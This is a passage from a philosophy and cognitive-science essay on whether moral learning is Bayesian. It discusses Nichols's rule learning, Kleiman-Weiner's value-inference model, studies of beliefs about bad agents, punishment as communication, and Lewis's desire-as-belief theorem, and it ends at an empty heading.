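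The size principle partly answers the objection. "Don't hit, except in self-defence" forbids fewer acts than "don't hit", so if adults condemn many blows but never one struck in self-defence, a learner should come to favour the rule with the exception. But "don't hit, except on Tuesdays" would gain support in the same way if adults happened to scold children for hitting only on other days, and children do not seem to consider that rule. Something other than the size principle must explain why they consider the self-defence exception, or give it a far higher prior than the Tuesday one.

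Mikhail raises the related objection that the theory assumes children already have the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrongness, and a set of hypotheses to choose from. Nichols admits this, but he claims only that general-purpose learning explains a key part of how people acquire morality, which is compatible with some innate concepts. Children also need the concepts of agent, intention and cause to understand non-moral events, so assuming them concedes little to the idea of a specifically moral grammar, though assuming the concept of wrongness concedes more.

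Mikhail's remaining objection is that describing how children might learn morality by general means does little to answer nativists, who say that such learning is unlikely, not that it is logically impossible. The experiments are stronger evidence than a description of what is possible, because they show people making the inferences in question. But most of the participants were adults who already had a morality, and the children in the parochial-norms study began to follow the size principle in their judgements only at about seven, long after they had begun to understand rules.

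The failure of nativism does not show that moral learning is Bayesian. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that people acquire moral norms through general learning and have no separate moral faculty, but rejects his view that this learning is Bayesian.

### From rational learning to rational belief

Nichols argues that because people acquire important parts of their morality by rational inference, those parts "enjoy rational credentials". He disagrees with philosophers such as Peter Singer and Joshua Greene, who argue that common moral distinctions come from emotional reflexes that respond to irrelevant features, such as whether a harm involves close physical contact. If people learned the distinctions from evidence, that reason for dismissing them fails.

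A child can learn which rule is enforced without learning whether it is morally correct. Mina's father scolds people for taking toys and never for standing by, so she can rationally infer that the rule in her house forbids taking. His scoldings also support the claim that standing by is morally better than taking, but only so far as he is a reliable guide to right and wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that whatever rule he enforces is morally correct. Five scoldings make her 97 per cent sure what his rule is, and five more would make her almost certain. But no number of scoldings can raise her confidence that the rule is morally correct above 70 per cent, because they are not evidence about whether her father is right.

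A child who grows up where adults condemn women for voting, but not men, can reason as well as Mina and still learn a rule that permits only men to vote. Partington and colleagues describe troubling parochial norms as a "garbage in, garbage out" problem and suggest giving learners better evidence. This is good advice for someone who already knows which rules are better, but the learner cannot tell from her own statistics that the adults around her have given her bad evidence.

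Nichols can answer that rational beliefs may be false. A detective who follows misleading clues is not irrational, and a small child who trusts her parents usually has no reason to do otherwise. That seems right about small children, but the defence is weaker for an adult who knows that other communities condemn different things, because she has a reason to ask why she should trust her own elders. Some of them may have good reasons for their rules, but the size principle does not supply those reasons.

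He also defends many common rules on separate grounds, as "ecologically rational", meaning that they help people achieve their goals in their circumstances. Rules about acts are easier to follow and enforce than rules that require everyone to minimise some kind of harm. This gives a society a reason to have such rules regardless of how anyone learned them. May notes that a nativist could give much the same explanation of why evolution produced the rules.

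Nichols is optimistic about moral progress. If people learned narrow rules from narrow evidence, different evidence should move them towards more inclusive ones. May doubts that adults change their minds this way. His example is the rapid shift in American attitudes towards gay people, which occurred across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so younger generations replacing older ones can explain little of it. No authority announced that "love thy neighbour" now applied more widely, either. In May's account, many people discovered that a child, friend or colleague they already loved was gay. They could not go on respecting that person's relationship while condemning others like it, and many resolved the inconsistency by accepting gay people in general.

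A Bayesian could describe part of this as learning from new evidence, since a father may find out that his daughter's relationship is nothing like he had imagined. The rest is harder to describe that way, because Bayes' rule is a method for updating consistent beliefs on new information. A person who has just noticed a conflict between two of his commitments can't use it to decide which one to give up. The father could have restored consistency by rejecting his daughter, as some fathers did.

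## Inferring what other people value

If Mina knows the household rules, she can predict what her father will scold people for, but to predict what he will do when no rule applies, she has to know what he values. Suppose he gives up a Saturday to help a neighbour move house. If Mina assumes that people act to get what they want, and sees that he gains nothing from helping, she can conclude that he cares about the neighbour. Planning means working out what to do from what you want, and psychologists call Mina's reasoning inverse planning because it works backwards from what someone did to what he wanted.

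A single choice usually has several possible explanations. Mina's father might be returning a favour, or he might help anyone who asked. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) give a mathematical model of how a child could use Bayesian inference to sort through such explanations, and then arrive at her own moral values by a step that is not Bayesian.

### Weighing other people's welfare

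The model starts with welfare, a single number for how well an outcome turns out for a person. A selfish person considers only her own. Anyone else also counts what happens to others, so the utility of an outcome to person *i* is

*U*ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)*R*ᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ

Here *R*ᵢ is her own welfare and *R*ⱼ is the welfare of another person *j*. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about other people overall, and αᵢⱼ measures how much she cares about *j* in particular.

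If Mina had to learn a separate α for every pair of people, she could not predict how her father would treat someone new. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore derive the α values from six principles. People give some weight to themselves, to their kin, to members of their own group, and to all people. They also give weight to those with whom they exchange help (direct reciprocity) and to members of a wider network of cooperators, such as friends of friends (indirect reciprocity). The six weights add up to 1. The weight on oneself determines γ, which is 1 minus that weight, and the other five determine α:

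αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ *w*ₚ*f*ₚ(*i*, *j*)

Here *w*ₚ is the weight on principle *p*, and *f*ₚ is 1 if that principle covers the relationship between *i* and *j* and 0 otherwise. The term φ represents any feeling *i* has for *j* that does not come from her principles, such as love or hatred.

Finally, people choose imperfectly. The probability of an act *a* is

*P*(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′))

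where the sum covers all the available acts. This is noisily rational choice. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, and the higher her β, the more reliably she picks the best option.

Suppose Mina's father puts a weight of 0.5 on himself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on his group and 0.1 on all people. Helping someone move would cost him 10 units of welfare and give the other person 30. His brother is kin, a member of his group and a person, so his brother's α is 0.5, and helping him is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 2.5. A stranger from another group has an α of only 0.1, so helping the stranger is worth −5 + 1.5 = −3.5. Doing nothing is worth 0. If β is 0.5, the probability that the father helps is 0.78 for his brother and 0.15 for the stranger.

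Mina can't see these weights. Suppose she is deciding whether her father has the weights above or is impartial, putting 0.5 on himself and 0.5 on all people. An impartial man would help either person with a probability of 0.78. A man with the weights above is just as likely to help his brother, so Mina learns nothing about whether her father is impartial if she sees him do that. If she sees him help the stranger, her probability that he is impartial rises from 0.5 to 0.84, and if she sees him refuse to help the stranger, it falls to 0.21.

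Even helping an apparent stranger is ambiguous, because that person may be an old friend of the helper whom Mina has never met. The model's learner therefore infers hidden reciprocal relationships along with the weights, starting from a prior that such relationships are rare. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues admit that some cases remain difficult. For example, a man who is kind to a few outsiders may be fairly impartial, or he may strongly favour his own group but make exceptions for friends outside it.

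The learner also assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for their group, and she infers the group averages and individual weights together. Suppose Mina has inferred that adults in her family put a weight of about 0.3 on kin, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single incident suggests that an uncle she has just met puts only 0.1 on kin, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Bayes' rule weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so her estimate for the uncle is 0.26, based mostly on what she has learned about other relatives. This means she needs to observe each new person much less, but she would form a stereotype in the same way if she had met only two or three members of some other group.

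Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues present the model as another answer to the poverty of the stimulus. In their simulations, however, the learner had much better evidence than a child does. It observed 500 to 2,000 decisions in a society of 20 agents, though few were by outsiders, and it remained uncertain about outsiders' values. The agents also made few mistakes. With a β of 5, they chose the better of two options 99.3 per cent of the time when the difference was a single unit of utility, and the stakes averaged 10 units or more.

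In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied a similar model to human judgements from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model assigns each respondent a weight for each of 18 features, such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. It then calculates the probability that they choose to swerve from the difference in total weight between the two outcomes. The researchers drew samples of 4 to 128 people from a pool of 10,000 respondents who had each judged 13 scenarios. They fitted the model to each person's first eight judgements and used it to predict the other five.

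The model's predictions became more accurate as the sample grew, because it treated individuals as variations on a group average. A version that treated each respondent separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to predict another's. The full model was also more accurate than versions that gave everyone the same weights. In a further sample of 1,727 Americans, respondents took longer to decide on scenarios where the model gave the two options nearly equal probability.

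These results show that information about a group helps an observer predict its members. But the observer was a computer program, and none of the respondents had to infer anyone's values. People may predict each other in some other way, even if the program's method works well.

### How the learner sets her own values

Once Mina knows what her parents value, she still has to come to value things herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners have preferences about which values to hold, which they call meta-values. One of these, external alignment, is a preference for sharing the values of the people one cares about. The learner chooses the weights *w*ₚ that maximise

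−Σᵢ αᵢ Σₚ (*w*ₚ − *w*ₚᵢ)²

where *w*ₚᵢ is person *i*'s weight on principle *p*, and αᵢ is how much the learner currently values that person. The solution is an average of other people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how much the learner values them. Suppose Mina values her mother three times as much as her father. If her mother puts 0.1 on their group and her father puts 0.5, Mina will put (3 × 0.1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.2 on it.

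The process then repeats. A small child attached only to her mother first adopts her mother's values. If her mother cares about their group, the child starts to care about its other members and takes on some of their values too. The stronger her attachment to her mother, the closer her values end up to her mother's rather than to the group's average. Adults can adopt the values of someone they admire in the same way, so a follower of Martin Luther King may become more impartial and a follower of a demagogue less so.

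An average always lies between the values that go into it, so external alignment cannot produce values outside the range that already exists in a society. Internal alignment can. It is a preference for principles that match one's feelings about particular people, an idea that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues adapt from work on moral consistency reasoning. The learner now maximises

−Σᵢ [αᵢ − Σₚ *w*ₚ*f*ₚ(*i*)]²

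which is highest when her principles alone would have her value each person as much as she actually does. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a runaway slave, and then finds that his feelings no longer fit the principles he grew up with.

Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.4 on her own group and 0 on all people. She knows ten outsiders and comes to love one of them, with a φ of 0.4. Her principles give this friend no value, so there is a gap of 0.4. She could close it by putting 0.4 on all people, but that would open an equal gap for each of the other nine outsiders, whom she does not care about. The best compromise is to put 0.04 on all people and reduce the weight on her group to 0.36, so that she values its members as much as before. She now cares slightly about all ten outsiders. But φ is added to whatever value her principles give her friend, so the gap reopens,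 and each time she repeats the adjustment, another 0.04 moves from her group to all people. After ten rounds she would have no weight left on her group, unless external alignment with the people around her prevented it.

Neither kind of alignment is Bayesian updating, because the learner maximises a utility, which requires no hypotheses about the world or evidence for them. If Mina becomes fonder of her teacher, external alignment moves her values towards the teacher's, even if she has learned nothing new about what anyone values. A modeller could reinterpret the squared differences as errors in noisy measurements, but would then have to say what Mina is measuring when she looks at the values of people she loves. In Mandelbaum's terms, the model is only locally Bayesian.

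Unlike Bayes' rule, internal alignment determines which of two conflicting commitments should give way in the case of the father with a gay daughter, but it does so by assumption. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that such a father could instead love his child less, or redraw his group's boundary to make an exception for her. Their formula excludes both possibilities by holding his feelings and categories fixed, so it cannot explain why some fathers change their principles and others reject their children.

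### Moral change in a simulated society

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then simulated moral change over generations in their society of 20 agents. The agents were split into two equal groups and began by caring mainly about kin and their own group. In each generation, some agents formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver. When 25 per cent did so and chose that person at random, impartial principles came to outweigh parochial ones after about three generations. At 15 per cent the change took many generations, and at 5 per cent very little changed.

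The agents changed more slowly when their attachments followed existing contact, because they mostly met members of their own group. When 25 per cent of agents formed new attachments, impartial principles took about ten generations to prevail. When the researchers switched off internal alignment, values hardly changed, however many attachments the agents formed.

The figures of three and ten generations come from a small simulation and are not estimates for any real society. With 20 agents, 25 per cent means five new attachments per generation, and if the agents choose at random, only two or three of those will be to outsiders. The simulations do illustrate how much might depend on whether people from different groups meet.

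The simulations also suggest an answer to Hanson's question of why moral change so often has a direction. If people keep forming attachments across group boundaries and adjust their principles to match, anyone who knows this can predict that their society will become more impartial. The martingale property does not rule out this forecast, because the agents are not updating beliefs when they align their values.

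In another set of runs, the agents started out impartial and formed attachments mostly within their own group. They did not become parochial, because impartial principles already cover one's friends. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet". But all the new attachments in these runs were positive. In the same model, an agent who comes to hate one person puts less weight on principles that cover that person, and can become more parochial. A society in which people formed new hatreds as often as new friendships might therefore not become more impartial.

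### Predicting who will hurt a stranger for money

Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) tested how people infer a single value from someone's choices in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*. Participants followed two agents who repeatedly chose either more money for themselves and more electric shocks for a person in another room, or less money and fewer shocks. Participants predicted each choice and then saw what the agent did. After every third choice they rated the agent from "nasty" to "nice", and in most of the studies they also rated how certain they were.

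*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) gives the formula the researchers used to generate the agents' choices. The value of the more harmful option is (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*, where Δ*m* is the extra money, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks, and κ measures aversion to harming others on a scale from 0 to 1. The "bad" agent, with a κ of 0.3, would give a shock for about £0.43, while the "good" agent, with a κ of 0.7, required about £2.40. If the offer was £5 for five extra shocks, accepting was worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 to the bad agent, who would usually accept, and −2 to the good agent, who would usually refuse.

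In the Bayesian model, a person holds an estimate of the agent's κ and revises it after each choice. Each revision equals the prediction error multiplied by a learning rate that falls as the person becomes more certain. In the first study, with 38 participants, the model accounted for their predictions with 87 per cent accuracy on average and outperformed simpler reinforcement models that left out uncertainty. By the end, participants' estimates of κ, as inferred by the model, averaged 0.33 for the bad agent and 0.68 for the good one, close to the true values.

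In *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder*, Siegel, Curwell-Parry and colleagues (2020) gave the task to 106 healthy adults and 43 patients. Models with changing learning rates again fitted better than models with a single fixed rate or with two fixed rates, one for helpful choices and one for harmful ones.

This is good evidence that people's learning rates change, but not all learners with changing rates are Bayesian. A reinforcement learner whose attention faded over the session would also learn more slowly towards the end, and a comparison with fixed rates does not rule that out. The 2018 researchers also excluded anyone who predicted worse than chance, including 87 of 253 people in one online study. That is reasonable if those people were not paying attention, but it means the results describe only participants who learned something.

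People also departed from the Bayesian ideal. The researchers had matched the two agents' choices so that an ideal Bayesian would learn equally well about both, but participants were less certain about the bad agent than the good one and revised their opinion of him more readily. On the model's scale of volatility, which measures how readily beliefs change, participants' beliefs about the two agents differed by 0.43, and an ideal Bayesian's by 0.015.

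Siegel and colleagues call this "asymmetric Bayesian updating", and their model fits it by estimating a separate volatility for each agent. Critics of flexible Bayesian models could reply that this describes the asymmetry without explaining it. To explain it, the researchers propose that bad people seem threatening and that threat makes observers less certain. Two further studies support this explanation. Participants who judged only two agents' basketball skill were no less certain about the weaker player. But when participants judged both the morality and the basketball skill of two equally skilled agents, their beliefs about the bad agent's skill were also more volatile.

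Another possibility is that people expect others to behave well and so find the bad agent more surprising. The researchers tested this by asking 30 people to predict how most people would choose. Their predictions averaged a κ of 0.445, not reliably different from the midpoint between the two agents. This counts against the explanation, though the sample was small. A third possibility is that the asymmetry is rational. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* notes that the results fit a Bayesian model in which people perceive bad agents as more changeable, so they give less weight to older evidence about them. Researchers could test this by asking participants how much they expect each agent to change.

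Siegel and colleagues suggest that volatile beliefs about bad people make it easier to forgive them. In a preregistered study, 364 participants rated an agent whose behaviour changed partway through. Ratings moved by an average of 19 points out of 100 if the agent had started out bad, and 15 points if he had started out good. But they moved about twice as far when an agent got worse (22 points) as when he improved (11 points), so people were not quick to forgive in general. The researchers also caution that giving someone a painful but harmless shock for money is a mild wrong, and that people may judge a violent criminal differently.

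The patients in the 2020 study had borderline personality disorder, which often involves unstable relationships and difficulty trusting others. The 20 who had not had the treatment under study were more certain than the healthy adults about the bad agent and slower to revise their beliefs about him. The healthy adults took part online while the patients came to a laboratory, so the setting may explain some of the difference. If the rest of the difference is real, two people can see the same behaviour and learn from it at different speeds for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

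κ is an exchange rate between money and pain, so a high κ could mean that someone cares a great deal about the victim, or that she finds money less attractive when she has to hurt someone to get it. Yu and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study of people making these choices themselves. On average, people wanted more money to shock someone else than to shock themselves. In those who showed this pattern most strongly, the dorsal striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards, responded less to money gained by shocking others. Differences in how participants' brains responded to the other person's pain did not predict the pattern.

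This finding is a problem for the basic version of Kleiman-Weiner's model, in which £5 adds the same welfare however someone earns it. An observer who used that version would mistake a distaste for dirty money for concern for the victim. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest an extension that subtracts a penalty when an act breaks a moral rule, which could accommodate the finding. But the observer would then have to work out how much of a person's restraint comes from the penalty and how much from concern for the victim.

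### Punishment as a message

Parents' scolding and praise are also evidence of their values. On a reinforcement account, a scolding makes the act less attractive, but a child can also treat it as a message. Suppose Mina's father praises her each time she gives the truck back. If all she wanted was praise, she would have a reason to take the truck again just to return it. If she treats the praise as a message, she will understand that he wants her cousin to have the truck.

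In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) investigated what kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. They asked people to train a virtual animal, giving feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and throughout the animal's learning in another. In both, people's feedback was fitted better by a model in which the learner treats feedback as information about whether an action was right than by one in which the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible. The same four researchers later reached the conclusion given in the title of another paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

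Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval. All of this is evidence about how people teach and what they expect punishment to achieve. A child could still respond to the unpleasantness of a scolding rather than to the message her father meant to send.

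Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, proposed that people who see someone punished infer how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher at the same time. Suppose that two of Mina's friends, Ana and Ben, see her father scold her brother for taking a toy. Both think there is an even chance that taking toys is wrong. Ana is 90 per cent sure that the father is fair, while Ben is only 30 per cent sure and otherwise thinks he is biased against the boy. Both expect the father to scold 80 per cent of the time if the act is wrong or he is biased, and 10 per cent of the time if neither is true. By Bayes' rule, Ana should now be 82 per cent sure that the act is wrong and Ben only 58 per cent, even though they agreed about the act before the scolding. Their confidence that the father is fair should fall to 84 per cent for Ana and 19 per cent for Ben.

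Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in a longer paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, tested this kind of reasoning in three preregistered experiments with 1,254 participants. The participants read about authorities in imaginary societies. Before and after learning of the punishment, they rated how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish and biased he was, and how wrong the act was, as MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes. Their initial beliefs affected how far each rating moved, and a Bayesian model of inverse planning captured the pattern. Participants with more authoritarian views started with different beliefs about authorities and interpreted punishments differently. The model predicts that seeing an authority punish people can entrench such differences. Researchers could test this by showing the same participants a long series of punishments.

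In Kleiman-Weiner's model, the effect of punishment also depends on whether the learner cares about the punisher. If a stranger scolds Mina, she may learn about the stranger's values without changing her own, but if her mother scolds her, she may also move her own values closer to her mother's.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022) argue in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* that people deciding whether to punish consider how observers will judge their motives. If Mina's father scolds her brother partly so that the cousin's parents will think he is fair, the scolding is weaker evidence that he minds about the toy.

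## Whether coming to value something is a change of belief

Someone who learns what other people value may not come to share their values. This is the basis of a short argument that Bayesian inference cannot be the whole of moral learning. Bayes' rule revises beliefs. Moral learning also changes what people care about, and a change in what someone cares about is not a change of belief. So moral learning must involve some other process.

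Suppose an anthropologist spends ten years in a village where people think it shameful to eat while a neighbour goes without. By the end, she can predict whom the villagers will blame in any quarrel over food, and explain their reasons as well as any elder. But when she goes home, she eats her dinner without a thought for the hungry man next door. Her beliefs about the village are correct, and more evidence about what the villagers value would not change how she feels. People with psychopathy may be real examples of moral knowledge without concern.

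A Bayesian can reply that the learner in the example came to believe that the villagers think sharing is good, but not that sharing *is* good. If she had come to believe that too, perhaps she would have wanted to share. The example therefore supports the argument only if someone could hold this further belief and still not care about sharing.

Much of what people call coming to value something is a change of belief. If Mina already wants her cousin to be happy and learns that he loves trucks, she will want him to have a turn with hers. *Supposition and Choice*, a paper on decision theory, calls this a doxastic change in expected value, one that results from a change in belief. In a valuational change, the person's underlying values change, as when Mina starts to care whether her cousin is happy. The premise that a change in concern is not a change of belief is plausible only for valuational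 changes. Even there, the distinction may not be sharp if, as the philosopher Peter Railton argues, emotions are evaluations that can be accurate or inaccurate.

### Lewis's theorem

The philosopher David Lewis examined whether wanting something could amount to believing it would be good. *Desire as belief* (1988) defends the view, associated with David Hume, that people are moved entirely by desire and use their beliefs to get what they want. Lewis's imagined opponent describes a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is a voter's old friend, sensible and cooperative, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly chooses Meane because he believes this would be good. Lewis answers that the voter did act on a desire, the "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which happened to be stronger than his "warm" desire for Neiss's company.

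That answer is hard to test, because a Humean can suppose that there is a cold desire behind any act. So Lewis also stated his opponent's view precisely enough to refute it. He used a decision theory developed by Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of a proposition *A* is

*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *A*)*u*(*w*)

Here each *w* is a complete way the world might be, *u*(*w*) is how much the person values it, and *P*(*w* | *A*) is its probability if *A* is true. Let *A*° be the proposition that *A* would be good. The Desire-as-Belief thesis is that for any rational person, whatever she has learned so far,

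*V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*°)

with desirability measured on a scale from 0 to 1. *Desire as belief II* (1996) contains a simpler version of the refutation, which goes as follows.

1. Suppose she learns that *A* is true. By Bayes' rule, her new probability for *A*° is her old *P*(*A*° | *A*).
2. The desirability of *A* stays the same. She calculated it by supposing that *A* was true, so finding out that *A* is true makes no difference.
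3. If desirability equals the probability of *A*° both before and after she learns this, then *P*(*A*°) = *P*(*A*° | *A*). In other words, how probable she thinks it is that *A* would be good must not depend on whether *A* is true.
4. Now suppose that she learns something else, that at least one of *A* and *A*° is true. This cannot change *P*(*A*° | *A*), because it rules out no possibility in which *A* is true. But it raises *P*(*A*°), because it rules out only possibilities in which *A*° is false. The two probabilities were equal and now they differ, so the thesis fails.

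Suppose Mina doesn't know whether her cousin is having a turn with the truck, or whether it would be good if he were. An aunt she trusts completely, who can't see the children either, calls out, "If he isn't having a turn, it would be good for him to have one."

| Possibility | Mina's probability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He has a turn, and this is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| He has a turn, and this is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
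| He has no turn, but one would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| He has no turn, and one would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |

After the aunt speaks, Mina's probability that a turn would be good rises from 0.6 to 0.75. But how much she wants him to have one depends only on the first two rows, whose ratio is still 3 to 2. If she gives a good turn a value of 1 and any other turn a value of 0, her desire stays at 0.6, so it no longer matches her belief.

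The thesis holds only in the trivial cases that Arló Costa, Collins and Levi name in the title of their paper *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995). Roughly, the person must already be certain about everything relevant, or have no preference between the outcomes. Requiring desire and belief to be only nearly equal, or proportional, does not help, because updating can drive them far apart, as Hájek and Pettit point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004).

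A real child might take the aunt's remark as a hint that turns are good in general, and so want more strongly for her cousin to have one. She would then have learned more than the statement in step 4. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks this is the natural place to challenge the proof. The proof assumes that a rational person could learn any proposition and nothing else, and he doubts that people can always learn a fact without changing their views about what is good.

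### What the replies save

Huw Price replied in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). Douglas Campbell writes in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (2017) that Price's argument shows the proof does not work against a slightly different thesis, *V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*° | *A*). Under this thesis, how much Mina wants her cousin to have a turn equals the probability that the turn is good, given that he has one. This probability is 0.6 both before and after the aunt speaks.

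Price's version ties desire closely to belief. Lewis objected that it amounts to *V*(*A*) = *P*(*G* | *A*), where *G* is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same evidence and the same priors would then all want the same things, which most opponents of Hume don't claim. Lewis called this stronger view comparatively unproblematic and did not try to refute it. Campbell responds that *G* could stand for a different proposition for each person, so equally well-informed people could still want different things.

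Campbell also argues that Lewis's original proof fails. If the Desire-as-Belief thesis is true, he reasons, the probability that *A* would be good is the conditional probability of a good outcome given *A*, and learning *A* cannot change it. But Lewis had argued in earlier work on conditionals that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a conditional probability. Campbell acknowledges this and replies that the earlier result is controversial, and that relying on it would be a new argument. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, treat the two results as part of one family, so the earlier result may rule out Campbell's reading even if the original proof fails.

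*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) proposed a causal measure of desire, which Williams explains. Lewis measures how welcome the news of *A* would be. Suppose Mina usually gives the truck back only when her father is home, and she likes having him there. The news that she is about to give it back is welcome partly because it suggests that he is home, though giving it back won't bring him home. The causal measure counts only what *A* would bring about. For each way things might actually be, Mina asks what would happen if her cousin had a turn. On this measure, the aunt's remark does affect her desire, since she learns from it that a turn would be good if he isn't already having one. Her desire rises to 0.75 along with her belief.

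This saves the thesis for the kind of desire that guides action. But Williams shows that whether this works depends on how one calculates what *A* would bring about. The proof doesn't apply to the method in this example, though he has separate objections to that method. He argues that other popular methods still lead to the contradiction for people who already know the relevant chances or causal connections.

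Hájek and Pettit's own reply is that the meaning of "good" may depend on the speaker's state of mind, much as the meaning of "here" depends on the speaker's location. Lewis's proof assumes that *A*° stays the same while the person's probabilities change. If "it would be good" means something like "I approve of it", then *A*° may become a different proposition whenever her attitudes change, and the proof no longer works. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, since for almost any degree of desire one can find some proposition with the same probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that a reply can be easy and still succeed, and that several established theories of "good" and "right" make the meaning of these words depend on the agent.

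This reply does little to explain moral learning, however. If "sharing is good" means "I approve of sharing", evidence that sharing is good can only show Mina that she already approves of it, which doesn't explain how she came to approve. Hájek and Pettit's proposal for "right" is more useful. In one version, the right act is the one the agent expects to do the most good, so Mina can change her mind about what is right by learning about consequences. But she will change what she does only if she already wants to do what is right.

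In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject step 2 of the proof. Economists often measure how much people want something by what they would give up to get it. People would give up nothing for what they know they already have, so on this measure, learning that *A* is true does change its desirability. Bradley and Stefánsson also have another objection to the simple thesis. Suppose that two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, but a probability close to 1 cannot double. If six friends fell in, the thesis would allow you a probability of at most about 1/6 that saving any given one would be good.

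The obvious remedy is to let goodness come in degrees. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to how good she expects them to be, and argues that this is consistent with decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent, provided that the content of propositions about value isn't fixed. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* finds that Broome's proposal and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases, so the question remains open.

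Lewis's theorem rules out only an exact match between desire and the probability of one fixed proposition, on one measure of desire, so it does not prove the premise that a change in concern is never a change of belief. The theorem also applies only to rational people, and Mina could fail to want what she believes to be good because she isn't perfectly rational.

If Broome is right, a rational person has one standing desire, for good things to happen, and everything else she wants depends on what she expects to be good. Bayesian inference could then account for all her later moral learning, but not for the standing desire itself, because evidence about what is good would not move someone who lacked that desire. A Bayesian would have to say that people are born with it or acquire it by some means other than Bayesian inference. It also seems unlikely that a general desire for good things to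 happen is why a four-year-old minds when her cousin cries.

### From having a rule to following it

Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* that people who learn a rule go on to obey it because representing a rule, in a basic form, automatically motivates them to follow it. He thinks people are built to follow rules quite generally. On his account, as May notes, natural emotions cannot explain moral motivation. A general motivation to follow rules would explain why Mina hesitates to take a toy even when nobody is watching, and why people obey rules that don't affect anyone's welfare, such as the rules of a card game.

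Mina's inference about which rule is in force may be Bayesian, but becoming motivated to follow that rule is not an inference. If people are built to follow the rules they represent, having the rule in mind causes Mina's motivation. Two learners could update on the same evidence in the same way, but if only one had this disposition, only she would act on what she learned.

Nichols also has to explain why the anthropologist, who knows the village's rules perfectly, feels no motivation to follow them. Presumably she represents them as rules for the villagers and not for her. If so, motivation depends on whether a learner thinks a rule applies to her, and she can infer that it does, as Mina does when she works out that a rule for her brother covers her too. But the anthropologist could know that the villagers expect their guests to share and still regard this as only the villagers' opinion.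 A learner must therefore take some further step, which might be called accepting the rule, before she is motivated to follow it.

Even then, a motive to follow rules is narrower than concern for another person, and it may not last once the rule is gone. Nichols offers his account as only part of the explanation of why people follow moral rules, and it does not explain why Mina might hold back for her cousin's sake.

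### Reasoning from one case to another

Adults can also come to care about more people by noticing that they treat similar cases differently. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. May draws on their book *A Better Ape* (2022) to explain how Americans' attitudes to gay people changed.

Parts of this process could be Bayesian. Bayes' rule cannot settle a conflict between inconsistent beliefs, but perhaps the father with a gay daughter was consistent because he thought she was an exception. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that her relationship is acceptable and 80 per cent sure that same-sex relationships are generally wrong. To be consistent, he must think it at least 70 per cent probable that both are true. If it is exactly 70 per cent, he gives 20 per cent to both her relationship and same-sex relationships in general being acceptable, and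 10 per cent to neither being acceptable. When he becomes convinced that she is not an exception, he has to rule out the 70 per cent possibility and rescale the other two to total 100 per cent. His probability that same-sex relationships are generally wrong falls from 80 to 33 per cent, and his probability that hers is acceptable falls from 90 to 67 per cent.

Bayes' rule does now favour the belief he holds more confidently. But if his confidence that his daughter's relationship is acceptable comes from loving her rather than from evidence, the outcome still depends on attachment. A father with the same evidence who started out 80 per cent sure about his daughter and 90 per cent sure of the general condemnation would end up 67 per cent sure that her relationship was wrong. A father who changes his mind about what is wrong has also not necessarily started to care about gay people he has never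 met. Under Kleiman-Weiner's internal alignment, he would come to care about them by adjusting his principles to fit his affections, but that is not an inference from evidence either.

May regards consistency reasoning as rational, though less statistical than the learning Nichols describes. He adds that people learn from each other. For example, telling people that a growing number of others are becoming vegetarian has led them to eat less meat. People who treat others' changes of mind as evidence could be updating as Bayesians. That might explain how a new attitude spreads, but not why the first people adopted it, since they had nobody to copy.

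### Taking over a carer's approval

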